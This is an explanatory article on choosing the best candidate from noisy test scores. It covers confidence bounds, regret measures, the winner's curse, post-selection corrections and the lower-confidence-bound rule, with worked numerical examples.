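# Choosing the Best Candidate from Noisy Scores: Lower Confidence Bounds, Pruning and a Separate Final Evaluation

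## What does it mean to choose the best from noisy scores?

Choosing the best candidate from noisy scores is a problem in statistics and decision theory. Someone must use test results to choose one of several options, such as crop varieties, drug treatments, factory schedules or computer programs. Each result depends partly on the option and partly on luck, so the option with the best results is not always the best one. The theory covers how to divide the tests among the options, how to choose one from the results, and how far to trust the winner's results.

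Statisticians took up the problem around 1950. Hong, Fan and Luo (2020), in *Review on Ranking and Selection*, trace it to farm experiments and drug trials. An experimenter of that time would test whether several grains gave the same mean yield. If the test showed that they differed, the experimenter still did not know which one to plant. The methods developed to answer this question are called ranking and selection. Machine learning researchers call their version best-arm identification, after the slot machine or "one-armed bandit", because a player facing a row of machines has to find the one that pays best.

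### The set-up

There are K candidates. Candidate i has an unknown true mean μ_i, the average score it would reach over an endless run of trials. Each trial of candidate i gives a random score, independent of all the others, from a fixed distribution with mean μ_i. Scores here lie between 0 and 1, which covers a game won or lost, a patient cured or not, and the share of a task completed. After n_i trials of candidate i, the tester can compute the sample mean μ̂_i, the average of its scores so far. The gap Δ_i is the best true mean minus μ_i, so it is zero for the best candidate. When the trials end, the tester names one candidate.

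### How far a sample mean can lie from the truth

Suppose a game program wins 60 of 100 games against a fixed opponent. It behaves like a coin with an unknown bias, and its sample mean, μ̂, is 0.60. Another 100 games might bring 55 wins, or 63. The standard error measures the typical size of this variation. For scores of 0 and 1, its estimate after n games is √(μ̂(1 − μ̂)/n), here √(0.24/100), or about 0.049. Averages of many trials roughly follow a bell curve, so the sample mean falls within 1.96 standard errors of the true mean about 95% of the time. That gives a 95% confidence interval from 0.50 to 0.70. The 95% means that if many testers computed intervals this way, about 95 in 100 of the intervals would contain the true mean. The standard error shrinks with the square root of n, so halving the width of the interval takes four times as many games, or 400.

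The bell curve is only an approximation, and with few trials it can fail badly. A program that wins 10 games out of 10 has an estimated standard error of zero, and its interval collapses to the single point 1. Jamieson and Jain (2026), in *Interactive Machine Learning*, turn instead to Hoeffding's inequality, which holds for every n and for every distribution of scores between 0 and 1. The probability that the sample mean exceeds the true mean by b or more is at most

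exp(−2nb²).

The same limit applies to falling short by b, so the chance of an error in either direction is at most 2·exp(−2nb²). Set this equal to a tolerated failure probability δ and solve for b:

b = √( ln(2/δ) / (2n) ).

With 100 games and δ = 0.05, the radius b is 0.136, and the interval runs from 0.46 to 0.74. It is wider than the bell-curve interval because its guarantee doesn't rely on an approximation. The program with 10 wins out of 10 now gets an interval from 0.57 to 1, which is much more sensible than a single point.

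This radius suits one candidate. A choice among 20 candidates involves 20 intervals, and a single bad one can mislead the tester, for example when a mediocre candidate has a lucky run. If each interval misses independently 5% of the time, the chance that at least one of them misses is 1 − 0.95²⁰, about 64%. The remedy rests on a simple fact, the union bound: the probability that at least one of several things happens is no greater than the sum of their separate probabilities. So the tester allows each candidate a failure probability of δ/K, and the K allowances add up to δ. Putting δ/K in place of δ gives the confidence radius

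b_i = √( ln(2K/δ) / (2n_i) ).

The radius includes K so that, with probability at least 1 − δ, all K sample means lie within their radii of the true means at once. The radius grows slowly with K because K is inside a logarithm. At 100 trials per candidate and δ = 0.05, the radius is 0.136 for one candidate, 0.183 for 20 and 0.230 for 1,000. The upper confidence bound (UCB) is the sample mean plus the radius, and the lower confidence bound (LCB) is the sample mean minus the radius.

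Two cautions go with the formula. It assumes that the tester fixed the number of trials beforehand. Someone who looks after every trial and stops at a flattering moment gives the interval many chances to miss. Jamieson and Nowak, in *Best-arm Identification Algorithms for Multi-Armed Bandits in the Fixed Confidence Setting*, therefore use a somewhat wider radius that holds at all sample sizes together. The formula also ignores how much the scores actually vary. A program with a true win rate of 0.98 gives very steady results, and Bernstein's inequality, which takes the variance into account, yields a radius of about 0.063 at 100 trials where Hoeffding's gives 0.136. (This treats the variance as known. A tester who has to estimate it loses some of the gain.)

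### Trying, choosing and reporting

People often treat three decisions as one: which candidate to try next, which to keep at the end, and what score to report for it. Suppose δ = 0.05 and candidate A has averaged 0.70 over 400 trials, with an interval from 0.63 to 0.77. Candidate B has averaged 0.75 over only 20 trials, so its interval is wider, from 0.42 to 1.

If there is time for more trials, B should get them, because B could turn out far better or far worse than A, while another twenty trials of A would change little. A rule that always samples the candidate with the highest upper bound would also pick B. If the trials are over, the choice is less clear, because B has the highest average but A has the highest lower bound. A tester who follows the LCB rule keeps A. A tester who keeps B should not report 0.75 as its true score. B was chosen partly because its score was high, and scores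 selected this way tend to be above the true value, a bias known as the winner's curse. An unbiased estimate for B requires new trials that were not used to choose it.

Keeping losses low during testing can conflict with choosing the best candidate at the end. Bubeck, Munos and Stoltz (2008), in *Pure Exploration in Finitely–Armed and Continuous–Armed Bandits*, contrast a trial on severely ill patients with the testing of a skin cream. In the medical trial, every patient on the worse treatment suffers, so the doctors care about the cumulative regret, which is the sum over all trials of the gap between the best treatment and the one used. The makers of the cream test their formulas before they sell any, so they care only about the formula they finally bring to market. Bubeck and colleagues proved that when the number of trials is large, the smaller the cumulative regret a method guarantees,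 the larger the loss it risks in its final choice. Methods with the lowest cumulative regret give a weak-looking candidate only about ln n of n trials, which is too few to find out reliably whether a good candidate merely started badly. With a moderate number of trials, a method designed for low cumulative regret sometimes also makes the better final choice.

### Two ways to count a mistake

The simple regret is the gap of the candidate finally chosen. If the tester keeps a candidate with true mean 0.72 when the best has 0.75, the simple regret is 0.03. Since the choice depends on luck, theorists average over it:

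expected simple regret = Σ Δ_i × P(the tester chooses i).

The probability of a wrong choice, or misidentification probability, is the sum of the same probabilities over all inferior candidates, without the weights Δ_i, so every mistake counts equally.

The weights matter most in a near-tie. Suppose two programs have true win rates of 0.600 and 0.599, each plays 100 games, and the tester keeps the one with more wins, breaking ties with a coin toss. The noise in the difference between their observed win rates is about 70 times the true gap, so the tester chooses wrongly 49% of the time. The expected simple regret is only about 0.0005, or one game in 2,000. If the true win rates are instead 0.60 and 0.30, and each program plays ten games, the tester chooses wrongly only about 9% of the time, but the expected regret is 0.026, about 50 times as much.

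The two measures can also rank two procedures in opposite orders on the same candidates. Suppose three candidates have true means of 0.80, 0.79 and 0.30. The first procedure keeps the 0.80 candidate in 60% of runs and the 0.79 candidate in the other 40%. The second keeps the 0.80 candidate in 90% of runs and the 0.30 candidate in the other 10%.

| Procedure | Probability of a wrong choice | Expected simple regret |
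|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 40% | 0.004 |
| Erratic | 10% | 0.050 |

Anyone who has to live with the chosen candidate would want the cautious procedure.

Suppose every candidate gets m trials and the tester keeps the one with the highest average. Bubeck and colleagues use Hoeffding's inequality to show that a candidate whose true mean is Δ below the best has a probability of at most exp(−mΔ²) of matching or exceeding the best candidate's average. It therefore adds at most Δ·exp(−mΔ²) to the expected regret. This bound is small when the gap Δ is tiny, because choosing the wrong candidate loses little, and when the gap is wide, because the tester rarely confuses the two. It is largest at Δ = 1/√(2m), or about 0.07 with 100 trials each, so rivals roughly that far below the best are the most worrying.

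The probability of a wrong choice also can't be kept low in every case with a fixed number of trials, because two true means can be arbitrarily close. In 1954, Robert Bechhofer addressed this by introducing the indifference zone, which is defined by the smallest difference worth detecting. His procedure guarantees a low probability of a wrong choice only when the best candidate leads by at least that difference. A related measure, the probability of good selection, counts the choice of any candidate within that margin of the best as a success. Hong and colleagues report counterexamples in which a procedure with Bechhofer's guarantee fails to meet this standard, since the guarantee doesn't apply when several candidates are within the margin.

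Simple regret needs no such margin, and it has the same unit as the score. *Asymptotic Optimality of Myopic Ranking and Selection Procedures* makes the related point that

 the average reflects both how often a choice goes wrong and what the error then costs; that 2022 paper uses the simulation literature's name for it, expected opportunity cost. Where scores translate into money, a tester can set the regret directly against the price of more trials. Chick, Li and Hong (2026), in *Economics of Selection in Ranking & Selection*, build procedures on this idea: they minimise the cost of sampling plus the expected opportunity cost of the final choice. A target such as "wrong at most 5% of the time" gives no such guidance, and it is hard to see why the target should be the same for a trial that costs a fraction of a cent and one that costs $100,000.

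### Where the problem turns up

In simulation studies, the candidates are designs for a system too complicated to solve on paper, and a trial is one run of a computer model. Hong and colleagues give the example of a schedule with three components and 50 options for each, which makes 125,000 candidates. In clinical trials, the candidates are treatments, and Chick and colleagues put the cost of a single patient observation at up to tens of thousands of dollars. In game programs, the candidates are the moves available at each turn, and the program plays out many random continuations before choosing one. Bubeck and colleagues were motivated by the Go program MoGo, and Lattimore and Szepesvári note in *Bandit Algorithms* that a bandit method plays a part in the tree search that AlphaGo made famous. In program search, software writes and rewrites candidate programs and scores them on sample tasks.

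The vocabulary differs between fields, sometimes confusingly. Chick and colleagues use "selection rule" for the final choice, while Jamieson and Jain use it for the choice of what to sample next.

| Term used here | Bandit literature | Ranking and selection |
|---|---|---|
| Candidate | Arm | Alternative, design |
| What to try next | Allocation strategy, selection rule | Allocation rule, sampling rule |
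| What to keep | Recommendation | Selection rule |
| Simple regret | Simple regret | Opportunity cost |

Bandit theorists usually assume that scores are bounded, or at least that their tails are no heavier than a normal distribution's, while simulation researchers usually assume that scores are normally distributed with unknown variance.

In many applications the candidates do not exist at the start, and the work goes in stages. A search phase generates candidates and scores them roughly, pruning drops the weak ones, and a final evaluation decides among the finalists. *Reactive Sample Size for Heuristic Search in Simulation-based Optimization* (2020) describes a ranking-and-selection step after the search as established practice. AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system in which language models improve programs, prunes during the search by giving a new program harder tests only if it does well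 enough on the earlier ones (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, *AlphaEvolve*, 2025). In *Where Should the Evaluation Budget Go in LLM-Driven Agent Scaffold Evolution?*, Luo, Huang and colleagues (2026) apply all the stages to scaffolds, the programs that direct a language model's calls and tools. Each run makes 80 proposals. Their method scores an initial batch on all 300 search tasks and later candidates on only 60, then evaluates the strongest further in a series of elimination rounds. They use a separate set of about 300 test tasks only to score the winning program.

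## Why does the winning score overstate the winner's true value?

The winning score is too high on average, even when the original test is sound, so the winner needs a separate test. Each candidate's sample mean is unbiased, meaning that over many repetitions it would average out at the true mean. But a candidate comes first partly through merit and partly through luck, so choosing the highest score tends to select a candidate whose score was raised by luck.

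### Equally good candidates

Suppose K game programs have the same true mean μ, and each sample mean differs from μ by an independent, normally distributed error with standard deviation e. The programs differ only in their errors, so the one with the largest error wins. Its score exceeds μ on average by

c_K × e,

where c_K is the expected value of the largest of K draws from a standard normal distribution (mean 0, standard deviation 1).

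| K | 1 | 2 | 4 | 10 | 16 | 100 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| c_K | 0 | 0.56 | 1.03 | 1.54 | 1.77 | 2.51 | 3.24 |

For a program that wins half its games, e is 5 percentage points after 100 games. The top scorer among four such programs will score about 55% on average, among 16 about 59%, and among 1,000 about 66%, although they all win half their games in the long run.

The older name for this effect, the winner's curse, comes from auctions, where the company that most overestimates an oil field's value tends to win it. In 1984, Harrison and March wrote about "postdecision surprise", the difference between a decision's actual and estimated results. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) gave the effect its second name. It considers analysts who estimate the value of several projects and recommend the one with the highest estimate. A client who always follows such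 advice should expect the chosen project to fall short of its estimate by an average of 0.85 standard deviations with three equally valuable projects, and 1.54 with ten.

The bias doesn't depend on normal errors or equal candidates. Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, gives a short proof. Call the winner w and the truly best candidate b. The winner's score is at least as high as b's score, and its true mean is at most as high as b's true mean. Therefore

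μ̂_w − μ_w ≥ μ̂_b − μ_b.

The right-hand side averages zero, because b's sample mean is unbiased. So the left-hand side, the winner's overstatement, averages zero or more.

Real differences between the candidates reduce the bias, because noise then determines the winner less often. Smith and Winkler simulated three candidates with evenly spaced true means. A programming error made the overstatements in their article too low, and *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* (Smith and Winkler, 2007) replaced them. At a spacing of one standard deviation, for example, the correction raised the overstatement from 0.22 to 0.54. The table gives the corrected values, with spacing and overstatement in standard deviations of the error.

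| Spacing | Average overstatement | Chance of choosing the best |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.85 | 33% |
| 1 | 0.54 | 73% |
| 2 | 0.21 | 92% |
| 3 | 0.07 | 98% |

The overstatement also shrinks when all candidates share some of the same error. If every program plays the same opponents and these happen to be weak, all the scores rise together and the ranking doesn't change. When each pair of errors has correlation ρ, the overstatement for equally good candidates falls to c_K × e × √(1 − ρ).

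### How much of a lead is luck

Usually the candidates differ, but the tester doesn't know by how much. Suppose their true means follow a normal distribution with mean m and standard deviation s, and each score again carries an independent error with standard deviation e. The scores then have variance s² + e², of which e² comes from luck. For a candidate that scored x, the expected true mean is

m + (x − m) × s²/(s² + e²).

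So on average, a fraction e²/(s² + e²) of the candidate's measured lead over the field average, x − m, is luck. The same fraction applies to the winner, because once we know x, we learn nothing more about this candidate's error from the others' lower scores.

If 16 programs have true win rates that average 50% with a standard deviation of 3 points, and each plays 100 games, then e is 5 points and the standard deviation of the scores is √(9 + 25), or 5.8 points. The winner therefore leads the average by about 1.77 × 5.8 = 10.3 points, of which 25/34, or 7.6 points, is luck. With 400 games each, e falls to 2.5 points.

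| Games per program | Average winning score | Winner's average true win rate | Overstatement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 60.3% | 52.7% | 7.6 points |
| 400 | 56.9% | 54.1% | 2.8 points |

The longer test produces a lower winning score but selects a better candidate, so anyone who compared two searches by their winning scores alone would prefer the one with the worse test.

The fraction is based on the true means having a bell-shaped spread. If most of the programs are nearly identical and one or two are outstanding, a very high score is more likely to be real than the formula implies.

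### When scores come out too low

So far every candidate has had a fixed number of trials. Many procedures instead give more trials to candidates that start well, which biases the candidates' averages downwards. A candidate with a lucky start gets more trials, which pull its average down towards its true value. One with an unlucky start gets few or no further trials, so its average stays low. In *Why Adaptively Collected Data Have Negative Bias*, Nie, Tian and colleagues (2017) proved that no candidate's sample mean is too high on average, and that it is too low whenever its results influence how often it is tried, provided two conditions hold. First, a better average must never make a candidate less likely to get the next trial. Second, when a candidate is passed over, its results must not affect which of the others gets the trial. Common bandit methods meet both conditions, including those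 that try the candidate with the highest upper confidence bound.

The smallest example has two candidates and three trials. Each candidate gets one trial, and the third goes to whichever did better, or to candidate 1 if they tie. Suppose both have a true success rate of 0.5. Candidate 1 misses a second trial only when it failed and candidate 2 succeeded, so its average stays at zero in that case. Over all eight equally likely outcomes, each candidate's final average has an expected value of 0.4375, which is below its true rate. But the higher of the two final averages has an expected value of 0.6875, so the winning score overstates the winner's true rate on average.

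There is no contradiction, because a different candidate wins from run to run. Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo (2019), in *Are sample means in multi-armed bandits positively or negatively biased?*, separate three sources of bias. For a candidate named in advance, the bias is

−Cov(μ̂_i, n_i) / E[n_i],

where Cov is the covariance and n_i, the number of trials, now depends on the results. If good averages go with many trials, the covariance is positive and the mean comes out too low. Stopping the experiment at a good moment has the opposite effect. Someone who tests a candidate until its first success and then reports the success rate will report 69% on average for a candidate that succeeds half the time. Choosing the candidate with the highest average also biases the reported mean upwards.

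The direction of the bias depends on whose score the tester reports and how the trials were allocated. If every candidate gets the same fixed number of trials, the winner's score is too high on average. If the tester samples adaptively with a fixed total number of trials, the score of any candidate named beforehand is too low on average. When the tester samples adaptively and then reports the winner, the net bias can be upward or downward. In a near-tie, picking the winner adds the most upward bias, so the winner's score tends to be too high. When one candidate is so far ahead that it wins almost every time, picking the winner adds little upward bias, so the downward bias can be larger, but it is small because that candidate also gets most of the trials. Shin and colleagues showed that the winner's mean is always biased upward under lil'UCB, a well-known method that samples the candidate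 with the highest upper bound, stops when one candidate has received most of the trials, and selects that candidate. They left the direction of the bias open for other best-arm methods.

Andrews, Bowen and colleagues (2022) point out in *Inference for Losers* that league tables overstate the units at the top and understate those at the bottom, which exaggerates the gap between them. If the tester also dropped the weak candidates early, their recorded averages are even less reliable.

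### The highest score can still be the right choice

The top scorer is still the best choice when all the scores are equally noisy and there is no prior reason to favour any candidate. The correction shrinks every lead by the same fraction, so the order stays the same. In the example with 16 programs, the winner's expected true win rate is only 52.7%, but every other program's is lower.

Berman, Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Valuing Winners*, separate the two issues with an identity:

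(winner's score − winner's true mean) − (winner's score − best true mean) = simple regret.

The winner's score cancels out of the left-hand side, so regret depends only on which candidate the tester chose. A correction that lowers the reported score without changing the choice can't reduce regret. In simulations of randomised experiments, choosing the candidate with the highest plain average gave the lowest regret, and corrections made afterwards by resampling the data didn't change the choice.

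The bias distorts reports and budgets. *Overcoming the winner's curse* (2024), a paper from Amazon, deals with companies that add up the measured effects of features they launched after successful tests. The totals can greatly overstate what a product group achieved, and the company may then give that group too many resources.

The overstatement is more dangerous when the winner is compared with an incumbent. Suppose the program now in use has a win rate of 55%, measured over thousands of games, and the best of the 16 newcomers scores 60.3% over 100 games. Switching appears to gain more than 5 points, but the newcomer's expected true win rate is 52.7%, so switching would lose more than 2 points on average. The newcomer's score is inflated because it was the highest of 16 noisy scores, while luck has almost no effect on the incumbent's.

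Unequal testing causes the third kind of damage. In the previous section, candidate A averaged 0.70 over 400 trials and B averaged 0.75 over 20. If true means in their field average 0.60 with a standard deviation of 0.05, about 17% of A's lead over the field is luck, against 79% of B's. The expected true means are then 0.68 for A and 0.63 for B, so the highest average points to the wrong candidate. (Choosing by these expected values, or posterior means, is the main alternative to choosing by lower confidence bounds.)

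### Correcting the reported value

The simplest correction is to test the winner again and report only the new results. Their average stays unbiased only if nobody uses it to choose again. If a tester retests four equally good finalists for 400 games each and reports the best result, that result will be about 2.6 points too high on average.

When no new trials are possible, the tester can use half of the existing ones to choose and half to estimate, but choosing from fewer trials makes the choice worse. For two programs that have played 100 games each and have win rates near 50% but 5 points apart, the formula of Berman and colleagues gives an expected regret of 1.2 points if all the games are used to choose and 1.5 if only half are. The loss can be much larger. In a simulated choice among 13 job-training sites, Andrews, Kitagawa and McCloskey (2023, *Inference on Winners*) found that splitting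 the data lowered the true effect at the chosen site by over 26%.

Another option is to multiply the winner's lead by s²/(s² + e²), as in the example. Smith and Winkler recommended a Bayesian correction of this kind. However, s is hard to estimate. A tester can subtract the noise variance from the variance of the scores to estimate s², which in the example gives 34 − 25 = 9. But with only 16 programs, the observed variance will often be off by a third or more, enough to turn the 9 into 0 or 20. The correction also depends on the shape of the distribution of true values. When Andrews and colleagues used data on American neighbourhoods to test intervals that assumed normally distributed true values, the share of intervals containing the truth ranged from 1% to over 80% depending on the region.

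Andrews and colleagues prefer a method that makes no assumption about the spread of true means. Because the winner must have beaten the runner-up, the method treats the winner's score as a draw from a normal distribution cut off below at the runner-up's score. The corrected estimate is the true mean that would make the observed score the median of this cut-off distribution. Suppose the winner scored 60 and e is 5. If the runner-up scored 50, the corrected estimate is within 0.2 points of 60. If the runner-up scored 59, it falls to about 43.5.

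The second figure is hard to accept as it stands, and it shows the method's weakness. In a close contest, the winner's score provides very little information after conditioning on the win, and the confidence interval can become enormous. Andrews and colleagues therefore recommend a hybrid that limits the result to an interval wide enough to cover all the candidates at once. Its guarantee holds on average over whichever candidate wins, but not for each particular winner. They applied both methods to choosing neighbourhoods where children from poor families later earn more. The uncorrected advantage of the selected neighbourhoods was 12.25 percentile points of adult income. The hybrid estimate was 10.27, with intervals averaging 3.58 points wide, and the purely conditional estimate was 8.19, with intervals averaging 21.46.

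Their job-training example suggests that the winner's curse doesn't explain every disappointment. In JOBSTART, an American trial of the 1980s, the best of the 13 sites, a centre in San Jose, raised participants' earnings by more than $6,500 over two years. The government tried to copy its program at 12 new sites, where earnings fell by $1,135 on average relative to the control groups. In simulations based on the trial, the winning site's effect was overestimated nearly 90% of the time, typically by almost $2,000. Yet on the actual data, correcting for the curse changed the San Jose estimate by at most $3, because the centre was so far ahead of the others. Andrews and colleagues had to reconstruct the standard errors from incomplete records, but even allowing for that, they conclude that the program probably did work better in San Jose than at the new sites.

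More recent methods aim for narrower intervals. *Locally simultaneous* intervals account only for candidates that could plausibly have won, and *Infer-and-widen, or not?* (2024) compares their width with the hybrid's. In *Flexible Inference for Winners with Conditional Validity*, Bakshi, Gao and colleagues (2026) add a little randomness to the selection. They report narrower intervals than existing methods give, with choices nearly as good as those from the plain ranking. No correction is best for every purpose. Berman and colleagues found that when candidates were tied, the least biased estimates came from splitting the data in two, choosing on each half and estimating on the other, then averaging the two estimates. When one candidate was far ahead, the uncorrected average did best. Corrections also often make the estimate noisier, so a company may fail to show that the winner improves on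 its current product.

Sometimes the tester only needs a lower bound on the winner's true value. The bound stays valid after the choice if it comes from a set of bounds that hold for all candidates simultaneously, since the winner is one of them. Rink and Brannath (2023) apply this to machine learning in *Post-Selection Confidence Bounds for Prediction Performance*. Researchers usually pick one model first and evaluate only that one on held-out data. Rink and Brannath instead evaluate several promising models on those data, choose among them, and widen the margin to account for the choice. In their simulations, the bounds held as often as intended, and with small samples the chosen models were better than those chosen the usual way.

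The confidence radius from the previous section gives a bound of this kind, because it already allows for all K candidates. For a winner that scored 60% over 100 games in a field of 16, the radius at δ = 0.05 is 18 points, so the tester can report a true win rate of at least 42%. This is cautious, since the winner's expected win rate in the example is about 53%, but the tester can compute it without knowing how good the other programs are.

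## How does the lower-confidence-bound rule work, and what does it guarantee?

The lower-confidence-bound (LCB) rule uses the bounds that protect a winner's reported score to choose the winner in the first place. It subtracts each candidate's confidence radius from its sample mean and keeps the candidate with the highest result:

choose the i with the highest μ̂_i − b_i, where b_i = √( ln(2K/δ) / (2n_i) ).

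Suppose candidate A has averaged 0.80 over 300 trials, B 0.90 over 10, and C 0.85 over 40. With K = 3 and δ = 0.05, the logarithm is ln 120, or about 4.79.

| Candidate | Trials | Sample mean | Radius | Lower bound | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 300 | 0.80 | 0.09 | 0.71 | 0.89 |
| B | 10 | 0.90 | 0.49 | 0.41 | 1.39 |
| C | 40 | 0.85 | 0.24 | 0.61 | 1.09 |

The LCB rule picks A, although A has the lowest average of the three, because A's true mean is very likely at least 0.71, while B's lower bound is only 0.41. B has the highest mean and the highest upper bound, though B and C would tie on the upper bound if it were capped at 1, the maximum possible true mean. The choice of A doesn't mean that A is probably the best.

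Much of the theory comes from offline reinforcement learning, in which a program must learn good actions from records of past decisions without running new trials. Researchers there call the rule "pessimism". Chen, Chi and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning*, contrast it with the upper-bound rule, which adds a bonus to encourage exploration. The lower-bound rule subtracts a penalty to guard against overestimated scores once exploration is over.

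### The proof

Call the truly best candidate \* and the chosen one w. Suppose that every sample mean lies within its radius of the true mean, which happens with probability at least 1 − δ. Rashidinejad, Zhu and colleagues (2021), in *Bridging Offline Reinforcement Learning and Imitation Learning*, then bound the loss of the LCB choice in four steps:

1. μ_\* ≤ μ̂_\* + b_\*, because the best candidate's interval holds.
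2. μ̂_\* + b_\* = (μ̂_\* − b_\*) + 2b_\*, which only rearranges the terms.
3. (μ̂_\* − b_\*) + 2b_\* ≤ (μ̂_w − b_w) + 2b_\*, because w has the highest lower bound.
4. (μ̂_w − b_w) + 2b_\* ≤ μ_w + 2b_\*, because the interval of w holds.

So the simple regret, μ_\* − μ_w, is at most 2b_\*, twice the radius of the best candidate. This bound doesn't depend on the radius of the chosen candidate.

It doesn't drop out for the other two rules. If w has the highest sample mean, then

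μ_\* ≤ μ̂_\* + b_\* ≤ μ̂_w + b_\* ≤ μ_w + b_w + b_\*,

and the regret is at most the sum of the two radii. If w has the highest upper bound, then

μ_\* ≤ μ̂_\* + b_\* ≤ μ̂_w + b_w ≤ μ_w + 2b_w,

and the regret is at most twice the radius of the chosen candidate. If A is really the best in the example, these limits are 0.18 for the LCB choice, 0.58 for the highest mean and 0.98 for the highest upper bound.

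The proof needs only K of the 2K one-sided bounds to hold, namely the upper bound for the best candidate and the lower bounds for the other K − 1. It doesn't need the best candidate's lower bound because if w is the best candidate, there is no loss to bound. The tester can therefore drop the 2 inside the logarithm, which shrinks the radius for A from 0.089 to 0.083.

The bound of 2b_\* is also a worst-case bound. *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces*, a 2025 survey, gives a tighter regret bound of μ_\* − (μ̂_\* − b_\*), the distance from the best candidate's true mean down to its lower confidence bound. This distance is at most b_\* if the best candidate's sample mean is no lower than its true mean.

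The four steps also work with any other candidate i in place of the best one. They show that w is at most 2b_i worse than candidate i, so the regret is at most the smallest value of Δ_i + 2b_i across all candidates. *Is Offline Decision Making Possible with Only Few Samples?* (Zhang, Zhai and Zanette, 2024) states the guarantee in this form. Suppose B is the best, with a true mean of 0.90, and A's true mean is 0.80. The bound from B is 0.98, but the bound from A is 0.10 + 0.18 = 0.28, so the regret is at most 0.28. A good, thoroughly tested candidate therefore limits the regret even when a slightly better one has had hardly any trials.

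With probability up to δ, some interval fails, and the loss could then be as large as 1. This adds at most δ to the expected regret. The tester can't compute 2b_\* from the results without knowing which candidate is best. But the tester can compute another limit on the loss, which is the highest upper bound, capped at 1, minus the chosen candidate's lower bound. This limit is 0.29 for A and 0.59 for B.

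The LCB rule maximises the value that the tester can count on, but it doesn't necessarily minimise the worst possible regret. The survey gives an example in which two candidates have both averaged 0.70, one with a radius of 0.10 and the other with a radius of 0.20. The rule chooses the first, but either choice could lose up to 0.30 against the other. Choosing between them by coin toss would lose at most 0.15 on average.

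*Pessimistic Risk-Aware Policy Learning in Contextual Bandits* (2026) extends the same argument from the average score to measures of risk, provided that a small error in the estimated distribution of scores causes only a small error in the measure. The loss again depends only on how accurately the trials describe the best option.

### Only the best candidate needs many trials

Suppose the best of 100 candidates has had 300 trials and the other 99 have had one each. At δ = 0.05, the confidence radius is 0.12 after 300 trials and 2.04 after one. Choosing the candidate with the highest LCB loses at most 0.24. If we instead choose the candidate with the highest mean, the bound on the loss can reach 2.15, which is uninformative because no loss can exceed 1.

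This suits records in which good candidates tend to have many trials, for example because doctors mostly prescribed treatments that worked. Rashidinejad and colleagues describe such records by a number C: each trial goes to a randomly drawn candidate, and the best one is drawn with probability at least 1/C. With N trials in total, it gets at least N/(2C) of them, except with probability exp(−N/(8C)). Putting this count into 2b_\* gives

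regret ≤ 2√( C × ln(2K/δ) / N )

with probability at least 1 − 2δ, as long as N is at least 8C × ln(1/δ). The number of trials needed for a given accuracy grows in proportion to C, but only logarithmically with the number of candidates. The tester doesn't have to know C to use the rule.

Chen and colleagues give a two-candidate example in which choosing the highest mean can fail no matter how many trials are run. The true means are 1 and 0, and each trial adds normal noise with standard deviation 1. The better candidate gets N − 1 trials and the worse one gets a single trial. That trial scores above 1 about 16% of the time, so for large N the expected loss from choosing the highest mean is near 0.16. Chen and colleagues prove that this loss is at least 0.075 for every N ≥ 2. Their LCB penalty for a single trial is about 3.2 at δ = 0.05, so when N is large the worse candidate would have to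 score about 4.2 in its only trial to win. The chance of that is roughly 1 in 70,000.

Rashidinejad and colleagues build a failure instance in which a lucky trial is nearly certain. They explain the idea with a best candidate that always scores 0.5 and others that succeed a quarter of the time: an inferior candidate with one trial and one success has a perfect average. Their formal construction uses N³ candidates, and the best one gets about 91% of the trials. For N = 500, one version has these numbers:

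- The best candidate always scores 0.667.
- Each of the other 125 million or so scores 0.70 or 0 with equal probability, so its true mean is 0.35.
- About 45 trials go to these others, almost always to 45 different ones.

About half of those 45 score 0.70 in their only trial and overtake the best candidate, so choosing the highest mean loses 0.32 almost every time. Rashidinejad and colleagues increase the number of candidates with N, which keeps this loss constant however large N gets. The expected loss of the LCB choice, by contrast, is at most of order √(ln N / N). They set δ = 1/N, which at N = 500 gives the best candidate a lower bound of 0.50 and a candidate that scored 0.70 in its only trial a lower bound of about −2.9, so the rule chooses correctly.

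The guarantee is much weaker than the rule's performance here. At N = 500, it limits the expected loss only to about 0.48, which is more than choosing the highest mean loses. This limit falls to 0.06 at 50,000 trials. The result also depends on the number of candidates growing. If the candidates and their shares of the trials stayed fixed, each one would eventually get many trials, and choosing the highest mean would then work well. The construction is closer to a search that keeps generating new candidates and tries most of them once.

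When the best candidate has had few trials, 2b_\* is large and the bound may guarantee nothing. For the same reason, the rule is a poor guide to what to try next. In an example from *Balancing optimism and pessimism in offline-to-online learning* (2025), the best candidate starts with an unlucky average and the second-best always scores 0.5. The LCB rule chooses the second-best every time, so the best candidate gets no more trials and its average never changes.

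### Choosing the radius

The proof works for any radius that makes the intervals hold. Hoeffding's formula, used so far, requires only that scores lie between 0 and 1. Its penalty is z/√n, where z is 1.55 in the three-candidate example. A larger z gives more weight to the number of trials relative to the average score. As Rashidinejad and colleagues point out, the rule picks the candidate with the highest average if the penalty is zero, and the one with the most trials if the penalty is extremely large. In the example, B wins if z is below 0.32, C if it is between 0.32 and 0.50, and A if it is higher. Hoeffding's z is at least 0.94 for any δ between 0 and 1, so the rule chooses A whatever the value of δ.

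**Empirical Bernstein.** Maurer and Pontil (2009), in *Empirical Bernstein Bounds and Sample Variance Penalization*, proved a version of Bernstein's inequality that replaces the true variance with the one observed in the trials, V_i. For K candidates at once, the radius is

√( 2V_i × ln(2K/δ) / n_i ) + 7 × ln(2K/δ) / (3(n_i − 1)).

The second term accounts for the error in estimating the variance. Its effect is small only when there are many trials, although the textbook *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (2025) describes it as relatively small overall. For a program that wins 98% of its games, with K = 3 and δ = 0.05, the empirical Bernstein radius is 0.156 after 100 games, and Hoeffding's is 0.155. After 1,000 games, they are 0.025 and 0.049. For a candidate like A, which succeeds 80% of the time, the empirical Bernstein radius becomes smaller than Hoeffding's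 only after about 1,300 trials.

**Subtracting a multiple of the standard error**, say 1.96, also takes the variance into account and gives much smaller penalties. It fails with very few trials, just where the rule needs a large penalty. One success in one trial gives a lower bound of 1, the highest possible score. *Position* (2025), a paper on testing language models, measured how often several kinds of 95% interval contained the true value in 80,000 simulated data sets of 3 to 100 trials. With few trials, intervals based on the standard error contained it less than 95% of the time. Only Wilson's interval and Bayesian intervals contained it as often as intended.

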